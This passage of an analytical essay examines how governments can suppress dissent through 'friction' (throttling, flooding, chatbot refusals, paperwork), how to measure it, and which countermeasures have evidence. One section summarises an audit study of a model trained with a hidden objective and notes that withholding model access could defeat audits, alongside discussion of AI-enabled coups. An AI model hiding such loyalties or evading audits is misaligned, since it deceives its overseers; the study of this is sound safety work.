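| High | 500 | 500 | 50,000 |

At the low threshold, more than 99 percent of the people flagged are harmless. At the high one, half of the organisers escape.

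Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that governments respond by swinging between the two, a pattern they call threshold whiplash. Their main example is China's "zero covid" policy. Local officials enforced harsh lockdowns for nearly three years, until protests broke out across the country in November 2022. Many protesters held up blank sheets of paper to express dissent without using forbidden words. On 7 December, the government announced a sweeping relaxation of the restrictions. The episode shows how damaging overreach can be, but it is less clear evidence about AI, because the lockdowns depended on human officials enforcing visible rules and the economy was also under strain.

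The dilemma is also milder for friction than for arrests. Detaining 500,000 harmless people would cause outrage, but if their pages merely load slowly, most of them will blame the network. A government that relies on friction can therefore set a lower threshold. It still misses 100 organisers, and it loses many honest complaints it would have wanted to read. The Chinese government does not seem ready to leave such decisions to software alone, since its rules on AI-generated content require human review of politically sensitive functions. As long as that is true, some of the people who could refuse or leak will still be involved.

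*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. It says these states control people through threats, which do not work on machines, and that automation will leave them with many redundant and resentful workers. The first argument matters only if developers fail to make AI reliably obedient. The second is stronger, but resentful workers still have to find one another, and friction makes that harder.

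### Coups and gradual disempowerment

| Path | Does it need a plan? | Likely pace | What people lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled coup | Yes | Hours to months | Control of the government |
| Gradual disempowerment | No | Years or decades | Economic, cultural and political influence |
| Control by friction | Usually, though overload can help by accident | Months to years | The ability to notice and respond together |

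Unlike an AI-enabled coup, gradual disempowerment doesn't require a small group to seize power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well because they needed people to function. Competition pushes companies and governments to replace people with AI, and those that resist fall behind. Each loss of human influence makes further losses more likely. For example, if automation takes people's wages, they may come to depend on payments from the state, which would then have power over them and no longer need their taxes. People might become richer and keep voting while losing influence, and in the worst case they could struggle to meet basic needs.

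Friction would weaken the public by keeping people from organising a strike, whereas automation would make a strike achieve little even if everyone joined. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Control by friction depends less on such progress, since the Chinese government was already practising it with human clerks and simple filters.

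On its own, however, friction probably cannot concentrate power to an extreme degree, because it provides neither soldiers nor money. A group that controlled every news feed but had no hold over the army, the budget or a dominant company could delay its opponents but could not give anyone orders. Friction matters more when combined with other sources of power, just as Bales expects several harms from AI to interact and do more damage together than separately.

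Before a coup, friction could hide preparations such as a change in who commands military AI systems. During the coup, a few hours of friction might be enough. In December 2024, South Korea's assembly voted to lift martial law within two and a half hours of its declaration, while citizens helped to block the doors. If delayed news had kept enough of those citizens at home until morning, troops might have reached the chamber before the vote.

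After a coup, friction could reduce the number of people the new rulers had to threaten. Friction would also help a group that never stages a coup, because courts find an open seizure of power easier to judge than a series of delays. *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading* (Hong, 2025) describes how the Constitutional Court examined five specific acts by President Yoon, including the deployment of troops, before unanimously removing him from office. In the invented democracy, a judge would have to consider a vacant post, a large pile of documents and a vague chatbot, and might find nothing unlawful in any of them.

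## Indicators that control by friction is growing

Friction is hard to detect because, unlike a ban, it often leaves no order for journalists to quote. The only evidence may be a number, such as a loading time or the length of a waiting list, and that number alone doesn't show what caused the delay.

Detecting friction therefore requires a baseline, an estimate of what the number would have been without interference. The best baselines come from comparing a service both with its own past and with similar services at the same time, much as the Arkansas study did with age groups.

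### Testing whether a site is blocked

The Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI) is a nonprofit whose volunteers test websites with an app on their phones and computers. Since 2012 it has collected more than 3 billion measurements from 245 countries and territories, according to OONI's *Measuring Internet Censorship*. The app looks up a site's numerical address, connects to it, sets up encryption and requests the page. A control computer elsewhere does the same. If the results differ, OONI records an anomaly. It automatically confirms a block only if the volunteer received a known block page or a false address that censors are known to use.

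Censored Planet, a University of Michigan project, tests for blocking without volunteers. It sends requests from Michigan to public web servers around the world, most of which belong to internet providers. It first asks each server for a site that does not exist and records the normal error message. Then it asks for about 2,000 real sites. If requesting a sensitive site breaks the connection instead of returning the normal error, equipment along the route may be reacting to the site's name.

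Both methods can misclassify faults as censorship, because unreliable servers and unstable networks also produce errors. Block pages are becoming rarer as more websites use encryption, so users more often see a generic connection error. OONI also depends on what its volunteers choose to test, and testing can be dangerous during a protest, when the data would be most useful.

Two other projects measure the network as a whole. M-Lab collects the results of internet speed tests, and IODA sends small test messages to addresses across a country. M-Lab's *OMG User Guide* compares what the four projects can detect.

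| Type of interference | OONI | Censored Planet | M-Lab | IODA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking of one website | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Blocking of a messaging app | Yes | No | No | No |
| Blocking of a VPN | Yes | Only with a special study | No | No |
| Throttling of one service | Yes | Only with a special study | No | No |
| Throttling of all traffic | No | Only with a special study | Yes | Yes |
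| National shutdown | Indirectly | In development | Yes | Yes |

### Testing whether a service is slow on purpose

Throttling is harder to establish than blocking. M-Lab's director explains in Ohlsen's *Throttling is a notoriously difficult occurrence to measure. Why?* that "slow" is relative, whereas a shutdown is either happening or not. The usual definition of throttling also requires intent, which a speed test cannot measure.

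OONI times the handshake, the exchange of messages that sets up an encrypted connection. A handshake with a given site involves roughly the same amount of data every time, so timing it works as a small speed test. OONI's *Throttling of Social Media in Türkiye During Protests* uses this test to study connections from 19 March 2025, when Turkish police detained Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, and protests broke out. That day and the next, handshakes with twitter.com took far longer than usual on the country's largest internet provider. They also took much longer than handshakes with 19 other sites, including Vimeo and Medium, that used the same blocks of internet addresses. Congestion on the shared route would have slowed those sites too.

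OONI found the same pattern for several services on 8 September 2025, after clashes between police and opposition supporters. The evidence is weaker for TikTok because volunteers had made few measurements of comparable sites.

Comparing services cannot reveal a slowdown if a government slows all of them equally. M-Lab can detect one by comparing a country's speed tests with earlier ones. IODA's *Shining a Light on the Slowdown* describes a similar approach, which looks for late or missing replies to test messages. But ordinary congestion is harder to rule out without an unaffected service for comparison.

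### A worked example

Suppose a video service normally reaches homes in a capital city at 10 megabits per second. On the day a protest begins, its speed falls by 60 percent to 4 megabits per second, so a clip that took 10 seconds to load now takes 25. Ten comparable services on the same networks slow from 10 megabits per second to 9.5. If the video service had slowed only as much as they did, it would also have run at 9.5, so it is 58 percent slower than expected.

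OONI's standard method might miss this slowdown. According to bassosimone's 2024 design note *OONI throttling experiment*, the method looks for "extreme" throttling, which makes a service at least ten times slower. Here the service is only 2.5 times slower, so monitors would need to test the speed of the service and its competitors frequently.

| Rival explanation | What else should slow down | Does the comparison rule it out? |
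|---|---|---|
| Crowds overload the phone network | Every service | Yes |
| A cable or data centre fails | Every service that uses it | Yes, if the comparable services use it |
| The test devices are faulty | Every service | Yes |
| Too many people open the video service | Nothing | No |
| The video service has a fault or suffers a cyberattack | Nothing | No |

If a video service slows down during a protest, the timing makes an unrelated fault less likely, but it doesn't prove that the government slowed the service. A protest gives the government a reason to do that, but it also gives people a reason to open the service, and the extra traffic could slow it.

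Further tests can separate these explanations. If the company's servers are overloaded, people using them in neighbouring countries should have trouble too. According to bassosimone, equipment that deliberately limits speed tends to hold it near a fixed value, such as 128 kilobits per second, while congestion varies more and often follows the time of day. Researchers can also contact the same server using a harmless site name. If the speed recovers, something on the route is slowing traffic based on the service's name.

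These tests could show that someone is deliberately slowing the service, but not who ordered it. *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (2025) describes techniques for locating a censor's equipment within a network, which can identify the provider responsible. If several competing providers slow the same service within the same hour, a government order is a more likely explanation than separate commercial decisions.

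Coincidences are another source of false alarms. Suppose an average service has an unexplained slowdown of this size on six days a year. The chance of one on a particular protest day is less than 2 percent. But someone who checks 20 services on 10 protest days makes 200 comparisons and should expect about three coincidences. The Turkish findings are more convincing than a single match because several services slowed at once, on the same two main networks, on two separate occasions.

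### Bursts of similar posts

Researchers can look for flooding by comparing the number of near-identical posts or articles after a sensitive event with the number on ordinary days. The method has worked well for scripted articles in Chinese newspapers. On social media, the baseline has to allow for festivals, when people write similar things anyway, and for real supporters who copy one another's slogans.

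AI makes it easy to defeat this kind of matching because a language model can change every word of a post. A common matching technique breaks each post into overlapping sequences of three words and calculates the share of distinct sequences that two posts have in common. A ten-word post contains eight such sequences. Changing one word in the middle alters three of them, so the two versions share 5 of 11 distinct sequences, or 45 percent. A program that flagged pairs with at least 50 percent in common would miss this pair.

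Software that compares meaning can catch reworded posts, but it also flags people who independently express the same opinion about an event. Monitors can instead look at how accounts behave. The surge in new accounts in Zhanggong in February 2014 would have stood out whatever the commentators wrote. AI-run accounts that are created gradually and post at different times would be harder to find.

Researchers also need data from ordinary days to calculate a baseline, and platforms have made such data harder to get. Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023. In 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Researchers who can see only a few suspicious posts cannot tell whether those posts make up 1 percent of a discussion or half of it.

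### Asking a chatbot the same question twice

An auditor can test a chatbot by changing only the country in a request, as Liu and colleagues did. A single audit shows only how the model behaves now, so to find out whether friction is growing, the auditor has to repeat the same requests, for example every month, and track the gap between the answers to the two versions.

Suppose a model refuses 10 percent of requests about each of two countries in January. By June, it refuses 25 percent of requests about one country and still 10 percent of those about the other. With 200 requests about each country, the 15-point gap has a margin of error of about 7 points, so it is probably real. With only 20 requests about each, the margin of error is about 23 points, and the gap could easily be due to chance.

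The auditor can also ask the model to describe criticism of different actors, such as the ruling party and the opposition, or the model's own developer and a competitor. A difference between the answers would not prove bias, because one actor may have done more that deserves criticism. The auditor can avoid this problem by inventing cases with identical facts, or by looking for changes over time that no event explains.

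Besides refusals, an audit should record whether an answer changes the subject or leaves out a fact that appears in the matching version. Liu and colleagues point out that a restriction built into a model stays in place wherever the model is run, whereas a filter around it affects only the provider's own service. Testing an open-weight model both in the company's app and on the auditor's own computer can help tell the two apart.

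Audits can miss problems too. An app may respond differently to an account with a long history than to a new test account. A developer who knows the audit questions can also train the model to answer them well, so the auditor would have to keep some questions secret.

### Forms, denials and backlogs

Researchers can measure friction in a public service by submitting test applications. They can count the steps and documents that a claim requires, time how long it takes, and compare the results with earlier years or with a similar service elsewhere. The agency's records show how many people it rejects, and why. A rise in rejections for missing paperwork suggests more friction, while a rise in rejections for high income may only mean that more ineligible people are applying.

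Denial rates can mislead because they leave out people who give up. Suppose 1,000 people qualify for a benefit, all apply, and the agency wrongly rejects 100, or 10 percent. The agency then introduces a much longer form. Only 500 people finish it, and the agency rejects 40 of them, or 8 percent. The denial rate has fallen, but the number of eligible people without the benefit has risen from 100 to 540. Only a survey of everyone who qualifies, like the one in Arkansas, would reveal this.

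Backlogs matter most in the bodies that supervise the government, such as audit offices, courts and information commissioners. A useful measure is the clearance rate, which is the number of cases an office closes divided by the number it receives. The office in the earlier example, which received 1,200 submissions a week and could read 1,000, would have a rate of 83 percent. The age of the oldest cases and the number of vacant posts help explain a low rate.

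A backlog can grow because someone is depriving the office of staff, because someone is flooding it with requests or because people are using it more, so growth alone does not identify the cause. An office can also improve its clearance rate by rejecting cases without reading them properly. The number of submissions is also becoming a worse measure of public concern. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that officials have treated well-written, carefully argued letters as a sign that people cared enough to make an effort. If AI writes most letters, officials can misjudge what the public wants even when every sender is real.

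### Who is getting around the barriers

Changes in VPN use can reveal new barriers within hours. After China blocked Instagram, for example, a little-known VPN app rose rapidly in the country's download rankings. Censored Planet is developing a way to monitor Google searches for VPNs, since a jump in searches after a shutdown may mean that people are looking for ways around the next one.

Political censorship is only one reason to get a VPN. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026) reports that by June 2026, policymakers in 10 of 38 countries had proposed, passed or implemented age checks for social media or other non-pornographic content. Teenagers and adults who do not want to hand over identity documents may use VPNs to avoid these checks.

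A fall in VPN use is even more ambiguous, because blocking, fear or lack of interest can cause it. OONI's tests help because they show whether tools such as Tor and Psiphon can still connect. If they can but use falls anyway, fear or lack of interest is a better explanation than blocking.

Prices measure friction more directly. By May 2026, during a shutdown that cut most Iranians off from the internet for about 88 days, providers were selling "Internet Pro" packages with access to the global internet. Vesteinsson reports that these cost five times as much as ordinary service and required customers to agree to surveillance. The government also raised the price of state-backed VPNs. Official prices are easy to track, but they don't include what people pay on the black market or the risk of punishment.

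### What the expert indices miss

Expert indices cover many countries and kinds of control at once. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* finds that freedom of expression is declining in 44 countries, more countries than for any other aspect of democracy it measures. V-Dem also works with the Digital Society Project, whose latest data cover 179 countries from 2000 to 2025 (Mechkova, Pemstein and colleagues, 2026, *Digital Society Project Dataset v8*).

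For this survey, experts on each country choose from fixed answers, and a statistical model combines their judgements. The Digital Society Project's *DSP Codebook v8* (2026) tells them to treat a site that the government has deliberately slowed like one that it has shut down, so a government that switches from blocking to throttling may keep the same score. Experts also rate how often a government interferes, and one that slowed social media only on the two most important days of the year would fall under "rarely".

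The survey has a larger gap on flooding. Its questions cover how often governments spread false information or misleading viewpoints on social media, but cheerful slogans and true stories about football might not count as either, even if they crowded out news of a disaster. None of the ten questions on digital media freedom is about AI assistants.

*Freedom on the Net*, an annual survey by the US organisation Freedom House, scores countries out of 100 on 21 questions. Its *Research Methodology* includes deliberate slowing of the internet in a question worth 6 points, which also covers shutdowns, centralised infrastructure and blocked apps. Slowing could therefore become severe with little effect on the total score. The survey covers flooding better than V-Dem's does, because it asks about hidden commentators and about instructions to emphasise or downplay topics. It also asks about legal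 orders that restrict what generative AI systems provide.

*Global Internet Freedom Declines for 15th Consecutive Year*, in Tech Policy Press, reports that Freedom House ended its contracts with outside researchers after losing government funding. Its own staff scored all 72 of the survey's countries in 2025, but the 2026 edition covers only 38 and pauses the other 34. Conditions worsened in 16 of the 38 (42 percent), compared with 27 of the 72 (38 percent) a year earlier. The difference does not show that decline is spreading, because Freedom House chose the 38 for variety, not at random.

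Both surveys are better at tracking a country over years than at detecting a new form of friction. Their experts can score only what somebody has noticed, so the scores depend partly on network tests and journalism, which friction can hinder.

### Signs of concentrating power

Many of these indicators can rise without anyone gaining power. A government that slows gambling sites creates friction, and so does a benefits office that loses half its staff, but neither necessarily escapes oversight as a result. Power concentration is a more likely explanation if the friction protects a particular group from oversight and that group then gains authority.

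One sign is that orders to restrict access stop going to a judge. İFÖD, a Turkish freedom-of-expression association, reports that social media was throttled for about eight hours. The president's office had not submitted its decision to a judge for approval, and neither the office nor the telecommunications regulator answered requests for information. Russia went further in February 2026, according to Vesteinsson, when it passed a law that lets its security service shut down the internet whenever the president issues a decree.

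Another indicator is temporary powers becoming permanent. In July 2025, Kyrgyzstan's president ordered every internet provider to send international traffic through a single, newly nationalised company. The monopoly was supposed to last a year from August 2025, but in August 2026 the authorities proposed extending it. Speed tests would not detect such a change, because the government gains more capacity to interfere with traffic before it slows any.

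It also matters whether influential people can buy their way out of the friction, as with Iran's "Internet Pro" packages.

Backlogs and vague chatbot answers are stronger evidence of control by friction when they affect some subjects more than others. If requests for documents about one ministry's contracts take 200 days, while similar requests about other ministries take 40, a general staff shortage would not explain the difference. It would be more worrying if the ministry then received new powers while the requests were still pending, and if the chatbot from the government's main AI supplier gave vaguer answers about that ministry than about others. Any of these facts could have an innocent explanation, but the more of the friction benefits the same group, the less likely it is that they all have one.

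### The indicators compared

| Indicator | Mechanism it detects | Data source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A site fails on some networks but works elsewhere | Blocking | OONI, Censored Planet | Technical faults look similar |
| One service slows more than comparable ones | Targeted throttling | OONI, repeated speed tests | Overload at the service looks similar |
| All traffic is slower than in the past | General throttling | M-Lab, IODA | Hard to separate from congestion |
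| Similar posts surge after a sensitive event | Flooding and distraction | Platform data, newspaper archives | AI can reword posts, and access to data is shrinking |
| A chatbot's answers change with the country or actor | Refusal and deflection | Repeated matched requests | The reason for the difference stays hidden |
| A right takes more time, steps or documents to use | Administrative burden | Test applications, agency records, surveys | People who give up are missing from agency records |
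| Cases pile up in oversight bodies | Overload or deliberate delay | Court and audit statistics, vacancy records | Genuine demand also creates backlogs |
| VPN use or prices change suddenly | New barriers, or fear | App rankings, traffic records, price lists | People use VPNs for many reasons |
| Expert scores fall | Censorship in general | Digital Society Project, *Freedom on the Net* | Throttling and shutdowns share a score |

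## Countermeasures and the evidence for them

Monitoring can show that a service has slowed down or a form has grown longer, but somebody still has to fix the problem. The evidence is best for cutting paperwork, because researchers have run randomised trials and counted how many more people received what the law promised them. The case for circumvention tools rests mostly on usage figures. Some measures against flooding have had measurable effects in the field, though few tests looked at whether people noticed what a flood might hide. Most safeguards for AI systems are still proposals.

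### Less paperwork

Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019), in *Take-Up and Targeting*, studied 30,000 older people in Pennsylvania who probably qualified for food stamps but did not receive them. Within nine months, 6 percent of those the researchers did not contact had enrolled, compared with 11 percent of those told they probably qualified and 18 percent of those who were also offered help with the application.

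Even with both, more than four fifths of the people did not enrol. Those who responded also had higher incomes and better health than people who enrolled without prompting, so an offer that people have to take up can miss those who need it most.

Automatic enrolment avoids this problem because people do not have to respond. Massachusetts used to enrol people who qualified for free health insurance in a plan if they had not chosen one, but later stopped. Shepard and Wagner (2025), in *Do Ordeals Work for Selection Markets?*, found that the extra step of choosing a plan reduced enrolment by 33 percent and disproportionately kept out people who were young, healthy or poor. Because this was a policy change and not a randomised trial, other events may explain part of the fall.

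An agency can enrol people automatically only if it already knows their income, address and existing insurance. A government could use the same combined records to find its critics or threaten their benefits, so automatic enrolment is safest where courts can limit who sees the data.

Reminders and clearer forms are cheaper. *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court* (Fishbane, Ouss and Shah, 2020) tested both on New Yorkers who had to appear in court for minor offences. A redesigned summons reduced missed appearances by 13 percent, and text message reminders by 21 percent.

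Reminders work less well when people still have most of the work to do. Bhargava and Manoli (2015), in *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits*, describe letters to 35,050 US taxpayers who had filed a return but had not claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit. A simpler letter raised the share who claimed it from 14 to 23 percent. Linos, Prohofsky and colleagues (2022) ran six large experiments in California for *Can Nudges Increase Take-Up of the EITC?* and found no effect on whether households filed a return or claimed the credit. A likely reason for the difference is that the taxpayers in the first study had already done the hard part, filing a return, while the California households still had to do it.

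These trials show what happens when an agency wants more people to apply, but an agency that uses paperwork to keep people away has no reason to try these measures. A legislature could require such an agency to publish the share of eligible people who receive nothing, though no trial has tested this remedy. US states do not have to report that share for food stamps.

### Circumvention tools during a shutdown

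Two free tools make blocking harder by routing traffic through volunteers' internet connections abroad. Snowflake passes a user's traffic through volunteers' browsers and phones into Tor, a network that hides who is visiting which site. Psiphon does something similar with an app called Conduit. The volunteers keep changing, so censors have no fixed list of addresses to block. Both tools require little technical knowledge from users.

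Both tools were severely tested in Iran in 2026. Vesteinsson reports that the government imposed a near-total internet shutdown for 20 days in January, while it was killing thousands of people during mass protests. Snowflake Daily Operations (2026), a group that runs one of the servers behind Snowflake, reports that the number of Tor users in Iran fell almost to zero after the shutdown began on 8 January. Between 21 and 27 January, the number of people using its server tripled. Many of them appeared to be in the United States, but the group thinks they were in Iran and the statistics recorded the wrong location.

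Psiphon's *To Russians with Love* (2026) reports more than 9.5 million daily users in Iran on 30 January, over a tenth of the population. About 200,000 Iranians abroad signed up to run Conduit within two weeks, and they carried nearly half of the traffic. Psiphon published these numbers to recruit Russian volunteers and subscribers, so it had a reason to stress its success. The 30 January figure comes after the twenty days that began on 8 January, so it probably shows how many people use such a tool when the network is back but heavily filtered.

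Disguising traffic does not help without a connection to carry it. During the longer shutdown that began on 28 February, Snowflake Daily Operations reported that Iran allowed access to so few destinations that Snowflake could not work. When that shutdown largely ended on 26 May, the number of users on the group's server nearly doubled. Proton VPN's sign-ups from Iran rose by about 6,000 percent, according to TechRadar's *Iranians want to reconnect with the outside world*.

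The tools worked better during a less complete shutdown in June 2025. *Characterizing Iran's Phased National Internet Shutdown in 2025* (2026) reports that Psiphon kept 1.5 million simultaneous users, about a third of its normal number in Iran. Ceno, a browser whose users pass pages to one another, grew from 600 active participants to about 8,000 within a month.

People need to install circumvention tools before a shutdown because they cannot download them once they are offline. According to RESET's *Internet Blocking in Iran*, the Tor Project advises people to install Snowflake ahead of time and said that its use had risen markedly during the protests just before a shutdown. Supporters who wait until a blackout begins will mostly reach people who had already prepared.

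When a government blocks things that people enjoy, demand for VPNs can spread widely, as it did in Russia. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Russian authorities expected in 2012 that only a handful of people would evade censorship. After they began restricting Instagram, Facebook and YouTube in 2022, VPNs became a mass product, and even people with little technical skill learned to install them. CEPA's *Blocked and Bypassed* reports that VPN downloads rose from 12.6 million in 2021 to 33.5 million in 2022, and that about 41 percent of Russian internet users relied on VPNs by 2025. China had a similar rush for VPNs after it blocked Instagram, but it has not seen one on Russia's scale in recent years.

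### Giving people a reason to look

Usage figures for a tool that bypasses censorship do not show what people read with it. Chen and Yang found that free access to the uncensored internet hardly changed what Beijing students read, but that temporarily encouraging them to read foreign news had a lasting effect. Organisations that distribute such a tool could therefore have it open on a page of current news, or suggest a few articles, instead of showing a blank browser.

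Good suggestions are hard to write. Researchers emailed about 260,000 people to encourage Russians to watch an uncensored video about the invasion of Ukraine. Behavioural scientists had designed eleven messages, and most of them did no better than the control messages. The best one nearly doubled engagement with the video, and it worked again six months later. Such campaigns should test several messages on a small group first, because experts could not pick the best one in advance.

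Circumvention also carries risks for its users. Vesteinsson describes the violent arrest and resulting death of an Iranian man whom the authorities accused of having a terminal for the satellite service Starlink. In Russia, the research group RKS Global found that many popular services checked whether their visitors were using a VPN. A tool that takes one tap to install may not warn users about such dangers, so guidance on what to read should also explain who can see what they are reading.

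### Public money in 2026

Much of the money for these tools comes from the US government, mainly through the Open Technology Fund (OTF), a nonprofit that pays providers to offer free VPNs in censored countries. Demand has soared, mostly in Russia and Iran, according to the fund's president in the Moscow Times article *U.S. Urges Big Tech to Boost Anti-Censorship Tools for Russians* (2025).

*Renewing Support for the Open Technology Fund* (Hogg, 2026) is written testimony to Congress by a supporter of the fund. Hogg reports that tools supported by the fund had as many as 46 million monthly users in the 2024 fiscal year, at an average cost of 7 cents per user per month. At that price, serving 46 million people for a full year would cost about US$39 million. Congress designated US$40.5 million for the fund in 2026, which would leave less than US$2 million for all other work, including research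 and security reviews. Hogg asked for at least US$60 million for 2027.

The fund's money has also been unreliable. The US Agency for Global Media, which oversees the fund, terminated the grant. A federal judge ruled on 26 March 2026 that the termination was unlawful and that the fund must receive US$43.5 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Open Technology Prevails in Dispute With US Media Agency* (2026).

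Supporters want to add a provision to the annual defence bill that would give the fund US$50 million a year and free it from the agency's control. DataRepublican (2026), a hostile commentator, objects in *Lame-Duck Lawmakers Plot $50 Million Annual Taxpayer Giveaway To An Untouchable Nonprofit* that the provision requires no annual audit and exempts the fund from freedom of information requests. Independence would protect the tools from another sudden cut, but a fund that helps people evade secretive governments should have to show where its money goes.

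Volunteer projects are even more fragile. *Snowflake Daily Operations 2026 July update, and a statement about Mullvad donations* (Fifield and Nordberg, 2026) reports that running the Snowflake group's server costs about €4,000 a year. The group had just given up its largest donor, a VPN company, because one of the company's chief executives had made a political donation. The remaining donors covered about a quarter of the cost. Tens of thousands of people use Snowflake at any one time, so a small grant could prevent a large loss of access.

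### Measures against flooding

A flood draws attention away from a subject, so the most relevant test of a countermeasure is whether it can draw attention back. *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas* (King, Schneer and White, 2017) describes an experiment in which 48 mostly small US news outlets agreed to publish articles on chosen subjects at times the researchers picked at random. In the week after publication, Twitter users wrote about 13,000 extra posts on the policy area covered, equal to 63 percent of a normal day's discussion.

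A few small newsrooms that work together can therefore get the public talking about a subject again. However, the evidence comes from a country with a free press, and a government that floods its own population usually controls the newspapers too.

Local media can also reach people whom online corrections miss. Schroeder and colleagues note that radio was the most widely used source of news across 38 African countries surveyed in 2024 and 2025. A false story can travel from social media to a radio talk show and lose the clues that would have exposed it, while the correction stays online. A trusted local station could stop the story or broadcast the correction. Schroeder and colleagues treat community media as an important intermediary, but nobody has yet tested their proposed safeguards against an AI swarm.

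Account takedowns reduce the supply of unwanted posts. In January 2021, Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts that had spread misinformation. *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (McCabe et al., 2024) followed more than 500,000 users and found that misinformation also fell among the removed accounts' followers. The study could not determine how much of the fall was due to the removals, because the attack on the US Capitol had changed the conversation in the same week.

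Takedowns also make flooding harder, but the people who run a flood can use the reporting system against their critics, as Chinese operators claimed to have done by filing false complaints about Hui Bo. Takedowns don't help when the platform takes orders from the government behind the flood.

Changing how a platform ranks posts clearly affects what people see. During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranking. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* reports that these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts, including more from untrustworthy sources. After three months, the researchers detected no significant change in the users' political knowledge or polarisation. A chronological feed also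 favours whoever posts most often, which helps anyone trying to flood a platform.

Prebunking means warning people about a manipulative technique before they meet it. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made short videos about techniques such as scapegoating and false choices. They showed some as advertisements on YouTube and tested 22,632 users within a day. Viewers were about 5 percent better at recognising the technique than people who had not seen a video.

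This result concerns how people judge a post they are already looking at. It does not show that they would stop looking at it or search for the news it displaced. A true story about football uses no manipulative technique, so the videos would give viewers no reason to distrust it. A warning against distraction would have to be different. For example, after a factory explosion, a newspaper could tell readers that officials have answered earlier disasters with a burst of cheerful posts, and list the questions that remain unanswered. There is no field evidence that this works.

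### Help for overloaded offices

An office that receives too many comments to read can start by grouping the duplicates. The Pew Research Center found in 2017 that only 6 percent of 21.7 million comments on the net neutrality rules were unique. Removing the copies would have left about 1.3 million to read. AI can now reword every comment, so software has to group them by the argument they make. Officials can then read a few from each group and answer the argument once, however many people sent it. However, the software may put an unusual objection in the wrong group, where nobody will see it.

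An agency can estimate how many comments are genuine by checking a random sample. In the southern Californian case, checking every message would have taken one person about 20 months. Checking 400 at random, at the same pace, would have taken less than two weeks and given the share of false ones to within about 5 percentage points, as long as most of the senders replied. In practice, few people answered the agency's staff, and those who didn't may differ from those who did.

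Sampling is also a poor way to find a rare but valuable comment. If one engineer among 20,000 writers has spotted a serious mistake in the rules, a sample of 400 has a 2 percent chance of including that letter. An office therefore needs to group the letters to find the arguments and sample them to check the senders.

Citizens' panels avoid a flood of submissions by selecting their members at random. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues favour them because campaigners cannot nominate themselves. Suppose a company can mobilise 1,000 of a region's 1 million adults. It could fill a comment box with their letters, but on a panel of 100, those 1,000 people would hold an average of 0.1 seats. Ireland used an assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens to consider its abortion law before the 2018 referendum. This shows that a panel can handle a bitter dispute, but not how it would withstand an AI-assisted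 campaign aimed at its members.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also describe online platforms where participants vote on short statements and the software highlights those that win support from opposing groups, so agreement counts for more than the volume of submissions. Both methods still need a way to verify that each participant is a real person, and a panel costs too much for routine decisions.

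### Safeguards for AI systems

Hadshar writes of AI-driven power concentration in general that "we don't know yet what works", because so few people have tried anything. This is true of every safeguard below. Some have laboratory evidence, but none has field evidence that it prevents power concentration.

Published rules for model behaviour would help outsiders recognise hidden friction. If a company states that its model treats requests about all governments alike, an auditor who finds it refusing to help with petitions in only one country has found a breach of that rule. Without a published rule, the company can call the refusal a design choice. Published rules can still be unfair, as with China's requirement that chatbots uphold "core socialist values".

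Outside audits check whether a model follows its rules, and they could also look for what Hadshar calls secret loyalties, in which a model appears to work normally but serves one person or a small group. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors can find something like this by training a model to pursue a hidden aim and asking four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed had only an ordinary customer's access to the model. This was a staged exercise with one model, but it suggests that a government or company could defeat an audit by denying auditors access to the model's inner workings and training data.

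Hadshar considers audits and better security inside AI companies fairly practical, but warns that people in authority could remove a safeguard once it became inconvenient. An audit therefore protects better if a court or legislature can require it than if the company can cancel it.

Omissions are easier to notice when people can consult several AI models. Suppose that each of three assistants leaves out an important fact 10 percent of the time. If their omissions are unrelated, someone who asks all three will miss the fact only once in 1,000 questions. If all three were trained on the same state media, asking the second and third may add almost nothing. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI from several suppliers. This would also have helped the invented democracy's parliament, which could not cancel its contract. Open-weight models add to the choice, but propagandists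 can run them too.

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Law-Following AI* that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal orders, including orders from officials. Such agents could replace some of the protection that reluctant soldiers and clerks provide now. They would do less against friction, because much of it is legal. In the invented democracy, no law prohibited the government from sending a committee 40,000 pages. In an autocracy, an agent that followed the law would carry out legally required censorship.

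AI assistants acting for citizens would search several sources, fill in forms, track deadlines and appeal against wrongful denials. The closest evidence is the Pennsylvania trial, in which human help with applications raised enrolment from 11 to 18 percent. Software might provide such help to far more people. However, US plaintiffs who apparently used AI to write their complaints did not win more often, and millions of assistants could overwhelm the offices they apply to. An assistant would also hold a detailed record of its user's income, health and political interests, so it matters whether it serves the user, its developer or the state first.

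### Identity checks and rate limits

Nearly every measure against flooding would work better if each person could have only one account. Suppose a platform limits each account to 20 posts a day. The network of 200,000 fake accounts that X announced in August 2026 could still publish 4 million posts a day. If identity checks cut the network to 2,000 accounts, it could publish only 40,000 posts a day.

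Supporters of identity checks can also argue that showing a document once is easier than filling in the complicated forms that overloaded offices may otherwise introduce. Fake accounts also harm ordinary users by burying their posts and making them doubt that anyone they meet online is real.

The case against checks is that they are themselves friction and create a record of who said what. Recent laws on children's use of social media provide evidence of both problems, because they require platforms to check users' ages. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord disclosed a breach at a contractor that may have exposed 70,000 photos of government identity documents. In April 2026, Turkey's parliament passed a bill that would make people verify their age through a government portal, though it was not yet in force by the end of May. Vesteinsson warns that the requirement would tie every social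 media account to a real name, in a country that routinely imprisons people for what they write online.

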